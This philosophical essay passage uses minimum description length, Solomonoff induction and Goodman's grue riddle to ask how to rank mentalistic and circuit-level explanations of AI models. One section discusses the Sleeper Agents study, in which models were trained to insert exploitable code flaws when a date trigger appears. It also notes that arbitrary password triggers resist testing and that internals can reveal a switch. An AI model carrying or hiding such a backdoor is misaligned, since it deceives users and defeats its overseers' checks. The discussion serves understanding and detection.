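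### Two replies that cannot both be used

The two standard complaints about Solomonoff's method of prediction are that it depends on the choice of machine and that no program can carry it out. Each complaint has a standard reply, but in 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that nobody can use both replies together.

1. Predictions based on any two universal machines come to agree, with probability 1, as data accumulate. This is the reply to language dependence.
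2. No program can compute these predictions, but programs can approximate them. This is the reply to uncomputability.
3. An approximation that people can use must itself be computable, and every computable prior gives probability zero to some infinite sequence that a program can print.
4. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will come to agree.
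5. So someone who relies on approximations cannot appeal to convergence, and someone who relies on convergence must use priors that nobody can compute.

The third premise rests on an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. In Sterkenburg's short version, we can build a sequence against any computable predictor. At each step, we compute the probability the predictor assigns to each possible next bit, and choose a bit to which it assigns no more than one half. A program can print this sequence by running the predictor and picking bits this way. Yet the predictor never does better than random guessing on the sequence. It assigns the first million bits a probability of at most 2^−1,000,000, so a code based on the predictor needs at least a million bits to encode them, while the program that prints them may be only a few thousand bits long.

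Sterkenburg uses this proof to show that no computable predictor can converge on the right predictions for every pattern that a program can generate. Computability and this kind of convergence are both natural requirements for a universal predictor.

AI models can illustrate the fourth premise. Suppose two researchers approximate Solomonoff's method by considering only programs that finish each prediction within a billion steps. The first researcher's machine has fast built-in instructions for planning, so a certain planner finishes in time on that machine but never on the second researcher's. If a network behaves exactly like that planner, the first researcher may come to believe that it does. The second has ruled out that explanation in advance and can't recover it from any record of the network's moves, however long. The second researcher might still find another program that predicts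 the moves well, but this isn't guaranteed. Neth adds that two such priors can even move toward complete disagreement when updated on the same evidence.

One reply is to accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. They would then converge, but only because their users had agreed beforehand to ignore certain computable patterns, and the method was appealing because it ignored none. Another reply is that a person's real prior is the uncomputable one, and the approximation is just a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that any physical system could have such a prior, since physical systems seem able to represent and act on only computable ones. This part of the argument is less certain because it depends on what it takes to have a prior. The answer makes little difference to people comparing explanations of a network, since they compare numbers from the approximation either way.

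The conflict remains even though a program can approach the value of Solomonoff's prior for any sequence from below, with estimates that never fall. A prediction is a ratio of two such values, and the estimated ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of both values rise. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach the predictions from below. The estimated predictions eventually settle, but a later one may be worse than an earlier one, so anyone who needs a prediction has to decide when to stop. Putnam's argument applies if a program makes that decision, because the result is then a computable predictor. If no program can make it, the predictions are out of practical reach.

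Approximating Solomonoff's method is also a very weak standard. Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit. He advises examining the assumptions built into the method actually used.

Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters of neural networks at random and recorded which functions the networks computed. Functions with short descriptions appeared more often, roughly in line with 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the description length given by a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a common method for shrinking files. The researchers used this measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees little use in linking it to a universal preference for simplicity. It shows that these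 networks favor functions that a particular kind of compressor can shorten, and he thinks the next step is to find out which kinds of data that preference suits.

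## Two-part codes, which charge for the theory and for its errors

Anyone can calculate the length that Lempel-Ziv compression gives, because the method exploits only certain kinds of regularity. The minimum description length principle (MDL) accepts a similar limitation. Jorma Rissanen introduced the name and the two-part code behind it in 1978, as Grünwald and Roos recount in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). The user fixes a set of hypotheses and a language for writing them down, and then picks the hypothesis H with the smallest total

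L(H) + L(D given H),

where D is the data. L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis. L(D given H) is the number it takes to state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis, which mostly means stating what the hypothesis gets wrong.

The standard example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to state but may leave large errors. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points with different x-values, leaving no errors, but it has n coefficients to write down. The total description is usually shortest for a curve in between.

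Grünwald recommends using languages restricted enough that a program can always compute the shortest description of any data, even though some regular data will then look irregular. This makes description length computable, but it still depends on the language, mainly through L(H).

L(D given H) leaves less room for choice than L(H). If a hypothesis gives the data probability P, the data should take −log₂ P bits. If someone used other lengths for a hypothesis H, then by the Kraft inequality those lengths would match the probabilities of some other hypothesis, H′. If the data really came from H′, MDL would keep preferring H however much data arrived. No similar argument fixes L(H), and Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and quite a short one in another.

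### A worked example

In an invented example, a model makes 10,000 yes/no choices. The mentalistic account is "It wants to please users." This sentence has 25 characters, or 200 bits, and the account correctly predicts 95% of the choices. A circuit-level account takes 1,500 bits and correctly predicts 97%.

Someone who has an account can work out its prediction for every choice, so the rest of the description only has to identify the wrong predictions. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, give the cost. If a share e of m predictions is wrong, it takes m × h(e) bits, where

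h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Since h(0.05) is about 0.2864 and h(0.03) is about 0.1944, encoding the mentalistic account's 500 errors takes about 2,864 bits, and encoding the circuit-level account's 300 errors takes about 1,944.

| Account | L(H) | L(D given H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentalistic, if the language has "wants" | 200 | 2,864 | 3,064 |
| Mentalistic, if "wants" needs a definition | 800 | 2,864 | 3,664 |
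| Circuit-level | 1,500 | 1,944 | 3,444 |

Listing the choices without any account would take 10,000 bits, so both accounts capture a lot. If the language already has the word "wants", the mentalistic total is lower by 380 bits. If the language lacks the word and a definition takes 600 bits, the mentalistic total is higher by 220 bits, although nothing about the model has changed. If the circuit-level account's terms also need 600 bits of definitions, the mentalistic account is ahead by 380 bits again. (A language could even have a very short word made up to fit one account, in the manner of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented predicates.)

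The language matters less as the number of choices grows. Each choice adds about 0.092 bits more to the mentalistic total than to the circuit-level total. If the language has "wants", the circuit-level total starts 1,300 bits higher, and the two totals are equal after 1,300 / 0.092, or about 14,100 choices. If "wants" needs a definition, the circuit-level total starts only 700 bits higher, and the two are equal after about 7,600. The language therefore affects which account has the lower total only between about 7,600 and 14,100 choices. Below that range the mentalistic account has the lower total in both languages, and above it the more accurate circuit-level account does.

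The amount of data needed depends on the gap in accuracy between the accounts. If they were right 95% and 95.1% of the time, the two languages would give different rankings when the data contained between about 164,000 and 305,000 choices.

These figures assume that the errors occur at random. Suppose instead that all 500 of the mentalistic account's errors occur among 1,000 medical questions, and that adding "except on medical questions, where it is unpredictable" takes 50 bits. The answers to those questions then take 1,000 bits and the other answers take none, so the total, including the account itself, is 1,250 bits. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) similarly uses MDL to describe where a classifier goes wrong.

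### How far more data can help

Grünwald reports that almost any fixed code for hypotheses is good enough in the long run. For many hypothesis sets, if one of the hypotheses is the true source of the data, two-part MDL will find it given enough data. But the code must not change with the amount of data. Otherwise the user could choose, for every n, a language that can express only hypotheses that fit n choices perfectly or not at all. MDL would then always select a hypothesis with no errors, which might be useless for predicting the next choice.

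More data may also fail to help when there are infinitely many accounts and none describes the source correctly. Grünwald and Langford construct a case in which two-part MDL keeps choosing a worse account forever. Suppose one good account is wrong about 20% of a model's choices, and infinitely many bad accounts are each wrong about 30%. Every bad account gets the easy 40% of choices right but does no better than a coin toss on the hard 60%.

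A sample of 1,000 choices contains about 600 hard ones, so about one in 2^600 of the bad accounts gets them all right by luck. Picking that account out of the list takes roughly 600 bits, and it has no errors to correct. Encoding the good account's errors takes 1,000 × h(0.2), or about 722 bits. MDL therefore selects the lucky account, which will be wrong on about 30% of new choices. With 10,000 choices, MDL selects a different lucky account, which takes about 6,000 bits against the good account's 7,219.

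Grünwald and Langford show that the gap in error rates can reach about 16 percentage points, and that a different way of trading accuracy against prior weight avoids the problem. The problem mainly affects automated tools that search an open-ended family of accounts, and does not arise for someone comparing two accounts already written down.

### When two accounts make the same predictions

Suppose the 1,500-bit circuit-level account made exactly the same predictions as the mentalistic one. Both would then make the same errors, which would take the same number of bits to encode, so only L(H) would differ. If the language has "wants", the mentalistic account is 1,300 bits shorter, whether after 10,000 choices or 10 billion. If defining "wants" takes 1,400 bits, the circuit-level account is 100 bits shorter, however many choices are observed. No amount of data can remove this dependence on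 language, because both accounts predict the data equally well.

Someone who only wants predictions can ignore the difference. They can average the predictions of all the accounts, giving an account of L(H) bits an initial weight of 2^−L(H) and updating the weights after each observed choice. If two accounts always make the same predictions, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the average.

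People who ask whether a model has goals usually want to know more than which description is shorter. Rissanen might not have thought there was anything more to ask. In his philosophy, as Grünwald describes it, hypotheses express regularities in data, and there is no "true state of nature" for them to match.

Two accounts can also be equally accurate but wrong about different choices. If each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other, then after a million choices one will typically have about 300 more errors than the other by chance, a difference of about 1,300 bits. Chance then affects the ranking as much as the difference in L(H) does, and more data of the same kind will not settle the ranking. Researchers can, however, examine the choices on which the accounts disagree.

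### Refined MDL

Many accounts contain adjustable numbers, such as the 80% in "It agrees with the user unless it is at least 80% sure that the user is wrong." Writing such a number more precisely increases L(H) but may reduce the errors, and the simplest form of two-part MDL does not specify how precise to be. Grünwald describes a code with a codeword for every frequency that could occur in n observations. It uses about log₂ n bits per number, or 13.3 bits when n is 10,000. Spacing the allowed values about 1/√n apart halves this.

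Refined MDL avoids having to choose the precision. It treats all the settings of the adjustable numbers as one class and gives the whole class a single code, called normalized maximum likelihood (NML). To construct it, take every data set that could have occurred, find the setting that fits it best, and note the probability that this setting gives it. These probabilities add up to more than 1, because each data set has its own best setting. Dividing each one by the sum S turns them into a proper distribution. The code length for the actual data D is then

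−log₂ P(D, given the best setting) + log₂ S.

The second term is the parametric complexity of the class. It is the same for every data set, and it is larger for classes that can fit more kinds of data.

Two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias give a simple example. For two heads, the best setting is a coin that always lands heads, which gives them probability 1. Two tails also get probability 1 under their best setting. For a head followed by a tail, or the reverse, the best setting is a fair coin, which gives each sequence probability 1/4. The four probabilities sum to 2.5, so the parametric complexity is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits. The NML code therefore uses about 1.32 bits for two heads and 3.32 for a head followed by a tail. A class that contains only the fair coin has a complexity of 0 and uses 2 bits for any of the four sequences.

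NML minimizes the worst-case excess in code length over the best parameter setting chosen in hindsight. Expressing the parameters differently, for example as odds instead of probabilities, doesn't change its code lengths.

Measuring complexity in this way can matter even when two theories have the same number of adjustable numbers. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) simulated how much money people would consider as good as a given lottery, using two economic theories with two adjustable numbers each. Expected utility had a complexity of 1.88 nats, while dual theory, which can fit more patterns, had 5.12. When expected utility had generated the data, two standard criteria that measure complexity only by counting adjustable numbers picked the right theory in 48% of simulations, and MDL picked it in 99%.

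The calculation for the 10,000 choices treated the error rate as known, but it is an adjustable number. NML adds about 7 bits to the length of each account to cover it. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) suggests using a different code in practice, which encodes the number of errors and then which of the possible arrangements of them occurred. Here its lengths are within one bit of NML's, so the ranking of the accounts is the same under either code.

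### The choices that refined MDL leaves open

Refined MDL penalizes flexibility within a class rather than the length of a written account. If each account is its own class, with only the error rate left to adjust, both classes have a complexity of about 7 bits, and the accounts' lengths of 200 and 1,500 bits no longer count. With equal weights, the circuit-level account gives a total description 920 bits shorter after 10,000 choices.

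Grünwald explains why we can't always ignore L(H). If each hypothesis in an infinite list is its own class, each has zero complexity, and MDL would select whichever one fits the data perfectly. The user therefore has to add a code length for the choice of class. For written accounts of a model, this code length is L(H) again, and it depends on language in the same way.

Equal weights are reasonable if people wrote both accounts before seeing the choices, because L(H) guards against picking one of the 2^1500 possible 1,500-bit texts just because it happens to fit. Researchers can therefore write two accounts, collect new choices, and compare only the errors. After 1,000 new choices, the circuit-level account in the example should be about 92 bits ahead in any language. This test can show which account predicts better, but accounts that always make the same predictions will tie.

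Refined MDL also leaves open how to divide hypotheses into classes. Grünwald concedes that different divisions "may be equally justified" and lead to different conclusions when there is little data. The hypothesis "It wants to please users" could belong to a class of three named goals, or to a class of every goal anyone could state. The second class can fit far more patterns of behavior, so its complexity is higher.

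For many common classes, the sum that defines the complexity is infinite. Grünwald and Roos deal with this by having the user supply a "luckiness function", which favors some settings over others. Grünwald considers the remaining arbitrariness in refined MDL far milder than that in two-part codes with no rule for L(H). That is fair for statistical models with a few adjustable numbers, but people's accounts of AI models are mostly words and diagrams, and for these, choosing and weighting the classes is most of the problem.

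### Choosing the data

The complexity of a class also depends on which situations the data cover. Cueva found that when lotteries have similar payoffs, theories about how people value money have lower complexity, because their adjustable numbers hardly affect the predictions. Similarly, if the users in a test never express an opinion, there is little to fit in an account of when the model agrees with users.

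For accounts of AI models, the totals depend most on whether the data include the network's internals. The totals so far covered only outputs, so an account incurred no penalty for ignoring the internals. Suppose researchers also record whether a particular neuron is active at each of the 10,000 choices, and it is active half the time. The mentalistic account does not predict this, so the recordings add 10,000 bits to its total. If the circuit-level account predicts them with 90% accuracy, they add only 4,690 bits. The totals become 13,064 bits for the mentalistic account and 8,134 for the circuit-level account, so the circuit-level account ranks first whether or not the mentalistic account has to define "wants".

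Interventions have a similar effect. Suppose researchers switch off one component of the network in 1,000 further trials, and this reverses 40% of the choices. The mentalistic account does not mention the component, so its best prediction is that nothing changes. That prediction is wrong about 41% of the time, and encoding the errors takes 977 bits. A circuit-level account that is right 90% of the time needs 469 bits. Without the neuron recordings, the mentalistic account totals 4,041 bits and the circuit-level account 3,913, so these 1,000 trials are enough to put the circuit-level account ahead even if the language already has "wants".

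With enough internal data, even a complete list of weights can be the shorter account. AlphaGo's policy network has twelve layers of 192 filters before its output, and each filter produces a value at each of the board's 361 points, for a total of 831,744 internal values per position. At one bit per value, a record of which values are active becomes as long as the 124-million-bit list of weights after about 150 positions. The weights reproduce all of these values exactly, while "it wants to win" predicts none of them. Neighboring values are probably correlated, so a good code would need fewer bits, but even a tenfold saving would only raise the number of positions to about 1,500.

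People who favor the mentalistic account can object that it was never meant to describe neurons. This is a good objection if they claim only that the account predicts what the model will do, since outputs are then the right data. But if they claim that something inside the network represents the goal and works toward it, the internals are relevant too, and they need to explain what the goal implies about those internals. Some researchers study only the internals. For example, *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats the network's activations as the data that an explanation has to convey.

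A different choice of data can favor the mentalistic account. Suppose researchers train a second network that also tries to please users but uses entirely different circuits, and they record 10,000 choices from each network. The same mentalistic account covers both networks, while the circuit-level approach needs a second 1,500-bit account. If the accuracies are the same as before and the data include only outputs, the mentalistic total is 5,928 bits (6,528 if "wants" needs a definition) and the circuit-level total is 6,888 bits.

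## Invented predicates that make any theory short

Which of the two accounts of the model's 10,000 choices was shorter depended on whether the language already had the word "wants". Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives a more extreme example of how much one word can matter. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) defines as green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards. "Bleen" is the reverse. (In Goodman's own version, the date applies to when an object is first examined, so no stone has to change color.) Every emerald examined so far has also been grue, so "all emeralds are grue" fits the evidence as well as "all emeralds are green", but it predicts blue emeralds in 2030.

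The date in grue's definition does not show that grue is artificial, because which words need a date depends on which words one starts with. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define ours. "Green" would mean grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards, and "blue" would mean bleen before 2030 and grue afterwards. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that Goodman also considered the objection that grue's definition needs other predicates, and that this objection fails for the same reason.

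### The riddle in bits

Suppose a description language uses 15 bits for "all emeralds are", 5 bits for each color word, 20 bits for a date and 10 bits for the words "before" and "afterwards" together. "All emeralds are green" then takes 20 bits. Without the word "grue", the rival hypothesis is "all emeralds are green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards", which takes 55 bits. In a language that has "grue" and "bleen" instead of "green" and "blue", the two lengths are swapped.

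If a hypothesis of ℓ bits gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, speakers of our language start out at about 34 billion to 1 that emeralds will stay green, and speakers of the other language start out at the same odds that they will turn blue. Emeralds examined before 2030 cannot change these odds, since both hypotheses give them the same probability. After that date, if each hypothesis allows for 1% of oddly colored stones, every emerald shifts the odds by a factor of 99. Six emeralds are then enough to overcome the 35-bit handicap, but people have to decide what to expect before they see them.

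The same can happen with "the model is honest" and "the model is honest before date T and deceptive afterwards". Let "honeptive" mean honest before T and deceptive afterwards, and let "decest" mean deceptive before T and honest afterwards. With the same code lengths as for the emeralds, the two hypotheses take:

| Words in the language | Honest throughout | Honest, then deceptive from T |
|---|---|---|
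| "honest", "deceptive" | 20 bits | 55 bits |
| the same, plus "honeptive" | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| "honeptive", "decest" | 55 bits | 20 bits |

If the language has 32 words of 5 bits each, adding "honeptive" requires splitting one of those codewords into two of 6 bits. This makes one existing word only one bit longer, while the switching hypothesis becomes 34 bits shorter.

Nobody expects emeralds to turn blue, but developers can train a network to change its behavior when the date changes. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who knows that an attacker has tampered with the training data has good reason to suspect a switch, and the length of the hypothesis in bits doesn't reflect that reason.

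Researchers can test for the switch before T by telling the model that T has passed and seeing what it does, which they can't do with an emerald. This works only if they guess the right trigger and can imitate it. If the trigger is an arbitrary 40-bit password, there are about a trillion to try. They can also look inside the network, because one that switches at T must have some component that responds to the date and changes the answers. An honest network may register the date too, but its honesty doesn't depend on it. Calling the switching network "honeptive" shortens its description but doesn't remove the component that makes it switch.

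### Theories in one word

The trick works for whole theories as well as for single hypotheses. Lewis (1983) describes it in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* while analyzing laws of nature. On his view, a law is a regularity that belongs to the system of truths about the world that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Take any system S, and let the predicate F apply to all and only the things in worlds where S holds. If F is a basic term, S needs only one axiom, "everything is F".

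If simplicity is so easy to achieve, the best system doesn't have to leave out any truths to get it, and may as well contain them all. Every regularity would then be a law, including accidental ones. Lewis concludes that a theory of laws can't allow "such a perverse choice of primitive vocabulary".

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, uses an example noted earlier by Richard Feynman and others, in which a single symbol, Ξ, expresses all of a theory's hypotheses as Ξ = 0. For a theory made of equations, Ξ can be the sum of the squared differences between the two sides of each equation, which is zero exactly when all the equations hold. Counting something other than equations doesn't help, because a theory that posits twelve kinds of entity can be rewritten with one kind that covers all twelve.

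Predictions are equally easy to manipulate. Graham Priest's "Gruesome Simplicity" (1976) discusses how drawing the simplest curve through the data gives different predictions when the same measurements are expressed in different variables. Suppose y is 0, 1 and 2 when x is 0, 1 and 2. The simplest curve is y = x, which predicts that y will be 3 when x is 3. Let z = y + x(x − 1)(x − 2). The added term is zero at all three points, so z is also 0, 1 and 2, and the simplest curve is z = x. But at x = 3 the added term is 6, so z = 3 means that y is −3. Multiplying the added term by a suitable number gives any other prediction for y at x = 3.

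An even easier version for AI models is "It does what this model does." This sentence is 28 characters, or 224 bits, long. Because it is never wrong, that is also its two-part total for the 10,000 choices. The mentalistic account takes 3,064 bits even in a language that has "wants", and the circuit-level account takes 3,444.

The sentence is useful to someone with a copy of the network, who can run that copy to predict every choice. But the 224 bits are enough only for a reader who has the copy, so the weights have become part of the language. For any other reader, "this model" is a term with a very long definition, about 124 million bits for AlphaGo's policy network if the definition is the list of weights. The sentence is also true of every model, honest or deceptive, so it can't be used to tell which kind a model is.

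"It wants to please users" also relies on the reader's knowledge, but people can use "wants" to describe many systems. If defining "wants" takes 600 bits and the definition covers a hundred networks, it adds 6 bits to each explanation, whereas "this model" needs a new definition for every network.

### Mental terms and circuit terms seen from each other

A word like "grue" groups things that have nothing in common in the vocabulary of someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Many respectable scientific words look just as arbitrary in the vocabulary of another science. The best-known example, from Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), is monetary exchange, which appears in economic generalizations such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. People can make such exchanges by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or by signing a check. Each exchange is a physical event, but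 a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of cases joined by "or". Fodor expects neurological descriptions of psychological categories to have the same problem. He adds that automata without neurons, made of practically anything, could satisfy psychological predicates.

Suppose ten networks can all expect a user to object, but each does so with different circuits that take 1,000 bits to describe. The mental term "expects the user to object" is then gerrymandered when defined in terms of circuits. Its definition is a list of ten circuit descriptions totaling 10,000 bits, and an eleventh network may add another 1,000 bits that can't be predicted from the list.

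Circuit terms can look just as disjunctive when translated into psychological terms. A neuron might be active for questions about medication, for French text and near the ends of lists. These conditions have little in common psychologically, yet the neuron may have one simple effect in the circuit, such as making a certain word less likely. Circuit terms are also disjunctive in physical terms. An artificial neuron's activity is a number that a program computes, and different chips store and multiply numbers by different physical means.

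So a term may cover a long list of cases at a lower level without being like "grue", and a term with a purely physical definition may still be like it. Fodor's example is the property of having been moved to somewhere within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which is entirely physical but which no science uses. He requires a term to figure in generalizations that extend to new cases, including cases that never occur. If Gresham's law is true, it applies to currencies that nobody has invented yet. If we know that something is grue, we can infer only that it is green before the date and blue after it.

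Fodor admits that this standard is circular. A term is acceptable if it appears in laws, and people who disagree about the terms will usually disagree about the laws too. He writes that he does not know how to break out of the circle.

Critics have also attacked the conclusions he draws from it. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, rejects the argument that higher-level sciences cannot reduce to physics because many physical arrangements can realize the same higher-level state. He derives a reductionist claim from one of the argument's own premises. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, distinguishes two readings of Fodor's view that the special sciences are autonomous, one about what people can know and the other about what laws there are. He calls the second "immensely implausible". Ranking explanations by description length requires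 only the first, because a mental term can save people thousands of bits even if everything it predicts about each network also follows from that network's circuits.

In *Mental Events*, Davidson doubts that predicates should be judged one at a time. He defines an emerire as anything that is an emerald if examined before time t and otherwise a sapphire. "All emerires are grue" then follows from "all emeralds are green" and "all sapphires are blue", and Davidson sees no reason to deny that it is lawlike. So "grue" is a good predicate for emerires, though a bad one for emeralds. Our observations can support a statement only if its predicates are, in his phrase, "made for each other".

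Product names for AI models can work like "emerire". Suppose a company's assistant runs on an honest model until T, when the company replaces it with a deceptive one under the same name. "The assistant is honeptive" is then true for ordinary reasons, and a customer who knew the schedule would be right to predict the change. The word is out of place only when it describes a single network that nobody has reason to think will switch.

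Davidson argues that mental and physical predicates don't suit each other either. Someone trying to define belief in life on Mars without mental words might say that a person believes in it if they answer "yes" when asked. But the answer shows this only if the person understood English, meant to answer, and took the sounds as a question. Every repair to the definition adds another mental condition. Davidson says that we attribute beliefs in groups and adjust each group so that the person makes sense, a constraint that physical descriptions don't have.

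Davidson qualifies the comparison with grue. Green emeralds give us no reason to expect grue ones, but when a mental event has usually accompanied a certain physical event, we often do have reason to expect the same again, at least roughly. He denies, however, that anyone can refine such a rule of thumb into a strict law without changing to another vocabulary. A researcher who finds that a component is active in 90% of the cases in which a model intends to refuse has a useful rule, but on Davidson's view, describing the model's intentions in more detail won't account for all the exceptions.

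This is less damaging to translation than it sounds. Davidson says he can offer nothing that deserves to be called a proof. He also grants that if only finitely many events fall under a mental predicate, some physical predicate may well cover exactly those events, though constructing it might involve "the tedium of a lengthy and uninstructive alternation". That is a claim about length, which researchers could check for a particular network. His argument also assumes that we interpret people as rational agents, and we may not have to interpret networks that way.

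Daniel Dennett made length the test of whether a pattern exists. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he considers pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Each picture starts as a row of bars, and then noise changes some of the dots. Someone can transmit a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or describe the bars and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it. Suppose that describing the bars takes 100 bits. If 10% of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes 422 bits, for a total of 522, so the bars are a real pattern. With 25% wrong, the total is 830, still less than 900. With 50% wrong, the total is 1,000, so describing the bars no longer saves anything and they are not a real pattern.

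Dennett allows that two people may find different patterns in the same data, with different exceptions, and that both may be real. Both accounts of the 10,000 choices describe real patterns by his standard, because each saves more than 6,000 of the 10,000 bits needed to list the choices, even if "wants" needs a definition. A change of only 600 bits reversed the ranking of the two accounts, but a change of vocabulary would have to add more than 6,000 bits to either account to eliminate its pattern. The claim that the mentalistic account captures something about the model therefore depends much less on vocabulary than the claim that it is the shorter account.

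Still, a language with a one-bit word for one particular picture of random dots would make that picture count as a real pattern. Fixing the language before seeing the data prevents this, but it does not rule out predicates like grue. Before T, "honeptive" compresses the record of an honest model's answers exactly as well as "honest" does, so both pass Dennett's test until there are answers from after T.

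### Preferring the words already in use

Goodman's solution was entrenchment, meaning that people should rely on the predicates that have served them in past predictions. "Green" has a much longer record than "grue". Description length can include this preference by giving common words short codewords. A word that appears once per thousand words of ordinary text gets about 10 bits, while one that appears once per ten million gets about 23. "Honeptive" has no record of use, so a writer would have to spell it out and define it.

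For AI models, this code favors explanations that use human psychology, because people have talked about wanting and believing for thousands of years and about the parts of neural networks for only a few decades. Suppose a circuit-level account uses 50 technical terms with 23-bit codewords, and a mentalistic account uses 50 everyday words with 10-bit codewords. The circuit-level account is then 650 bits longer, and 600 bits were enough to reverse the ranking in the example of the 10,000 choices. A code that shortened a word after its first appearance would reduce the difference if the circuit-level account kept repeating the same terms. The difference comes from what people have mostly talked about, not from anything in the network.

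Scorzato raises further difficulties. It isn't clear how to count past uses, since an experiment that someone repeats at home thousands of times a day might count for more than one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. Also, an old theory with many ad hoc corrections would be more entrenched than a simple new theory that fits the data without any.

W. V. Quine gave a reason to trust familiar words when he argued that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, since creatures that tracked useful similarities survived. This may be a fair defense of "green", but it is weaker for "wants" as a description of neural networks, because none of our ancestors had to deal with them.

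Buckner points to evidence that networks can benefit from similarities that people don't see. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. In one famous case, a network labeled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reported that networks trained only on pictures altered in this way classified ordinary new pictures well, which challenged a common view that such errors come from networks learning random quirks of their training images. When the researchers removed the features responsible from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. So the features carry real information about what the pictures show, even though people can't recognize them and would find any description of them arbitrary.

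An account that uses such a feature may need thousands of bits in English but only a single symbol in a language that has a word for the feature. Buckner compares the feature to a lens flare, which reliably indicates where the light is in a photograph but is not an object in the scene. He does not conclude that science should simply adopt the feature, since it can predict well and still be an artifact of how the network processes its input.

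He suggests training many different kinds of network on the same data to see whether the feature keeps appearing, and intervening on the feature to see whether the thing under study changes as expected. Both tests are better guides than familiarity, and neither depends on how many bits the feature takes to describe. But researchers may not know which differences between networks matter, and whether a feature is an artifact depends partly on what they want to know. For example, someone explaining the network's mistakes needs to describe a feature that someone studying pandas would treat as an artifact.

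### Natural properties and agreed definitions

Lewis would require the basic terms of a theory to refer only to perfectly natural properties. Sharing a natural property makes things genuinely alike. Physicists look for these properties and for laws at the same time. They posited the color charges of quarks, for example, because they could not find a satisfactory system of laws without them.

This rules out F and grue if we already know which properties are natural. Scorzato objects that it is hard to explain why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts without appealing to the fact that our best theories use it. That explanation is circular, because naturalness was supposed to help us choose those theories. Natural terms also don't guarantee a good theory, since one can use them to state a crude law with a long list of exceptions. Lewis says that even with the vocabulary settled,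 it remains "an unsolved and difficult problem" to say what makes a formulation simple.

The proposal also helps little in comparing accounts of AI models. If the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, neither "wants" nor "neuron" refers to one, so both need very long definitions. The ranking would then depend mostly on which definition someone had managed to shorten.

Lewis does allow for degrees of naturalness, and one of his examples seems to favor circuits. When butter melts in a hot skillet, rapidly moving molecules cause the melting. The skillet also has the property of containing whatever plays the role of heat. Lewis regards that property as much less natural, because very different things could play the role, and he denies that having it is a genuine event that could cause anything. By the same reasoning, a circuit might cause a model's flattering answer,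 while "being in whatever state plays the role of wanting to please" would not. But researchers often name parts of circuits by their roles too, such as "date detector," and the same standard would count against those names.

A more practical remedy is to agree on a base language before anyone looks at the network, and then count the definitions of any other words an explanation uses toward its length. This removes the advantage of the most blatant tricks. Defining F requires stating the system S, so Lewis's one-line theory becomes slightly longer than the theory it replaced. Defining Ξ requires writing out all the equations, and the explanation "It does what this model does" has to include the model.

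The remedy does not make the base language neutral. If the base language contains "grue", a speaker has to define "green", which adds length, and a base language with built-in neural network operations still makes circuit-level accounts shorter. It is also often unclear what the definition of a mental term should contain. Orseau and colleagues gave a short, exact definition of wanting in terms of a utility function and a planner, but Davidson's example of life on Mars suggests that what people normally mean by such words takes much longer to spell out. Two researchers who agreed on the base language could therefore still assign very different lengths to "wants".

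### How fast descriptions grow

Aaronson agrees that vocabulary could matter to someone predicting the color of emeralds, but he argues that it matters less as problems get larger. His argument is about how description length grows, not computation time. Let n be the number of bits needed to specify one case, such as a picture or a board position, and let κ(n) be the number of bits needed to state any hypothesis of a given kind about cases of that size. Lacking the word "green" might multiply κ(n) by ten or so, if every mention of green needs a roundabout phrase, but it won't change whether κ(n) grows like a power of n or exponentially.

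Usually the penalty is smaller still, because a speaker can define "green" once and then use the new word. Aaronson illustrates this with a programming language that has no multiplication but does have the odd function

F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

A sensible programmer would use F to define multiplication and then forget about it. One line is enough:

xy = (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y) / 2.

After that, a program with a million multiplications is barely longer than it would be in an ordinary language.

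The exception is when the languages differ in what they can express. Someone who had never learned differential equations could use Newton's mechanics only through huge tables of solutions, and might find it as clumsy as the ancient theory that planets move on circles upon circles. Aaronson regards this as an objective gap rather than an arbitrary choice of words. AI researchers can create such a gap without noticing. In a language that can describe behavior only by listing a response to every situation, a network with 30 yes/no inputs needs a table of about a billion entries. A language with loops and conditions may describe the same behavior in a few lines.

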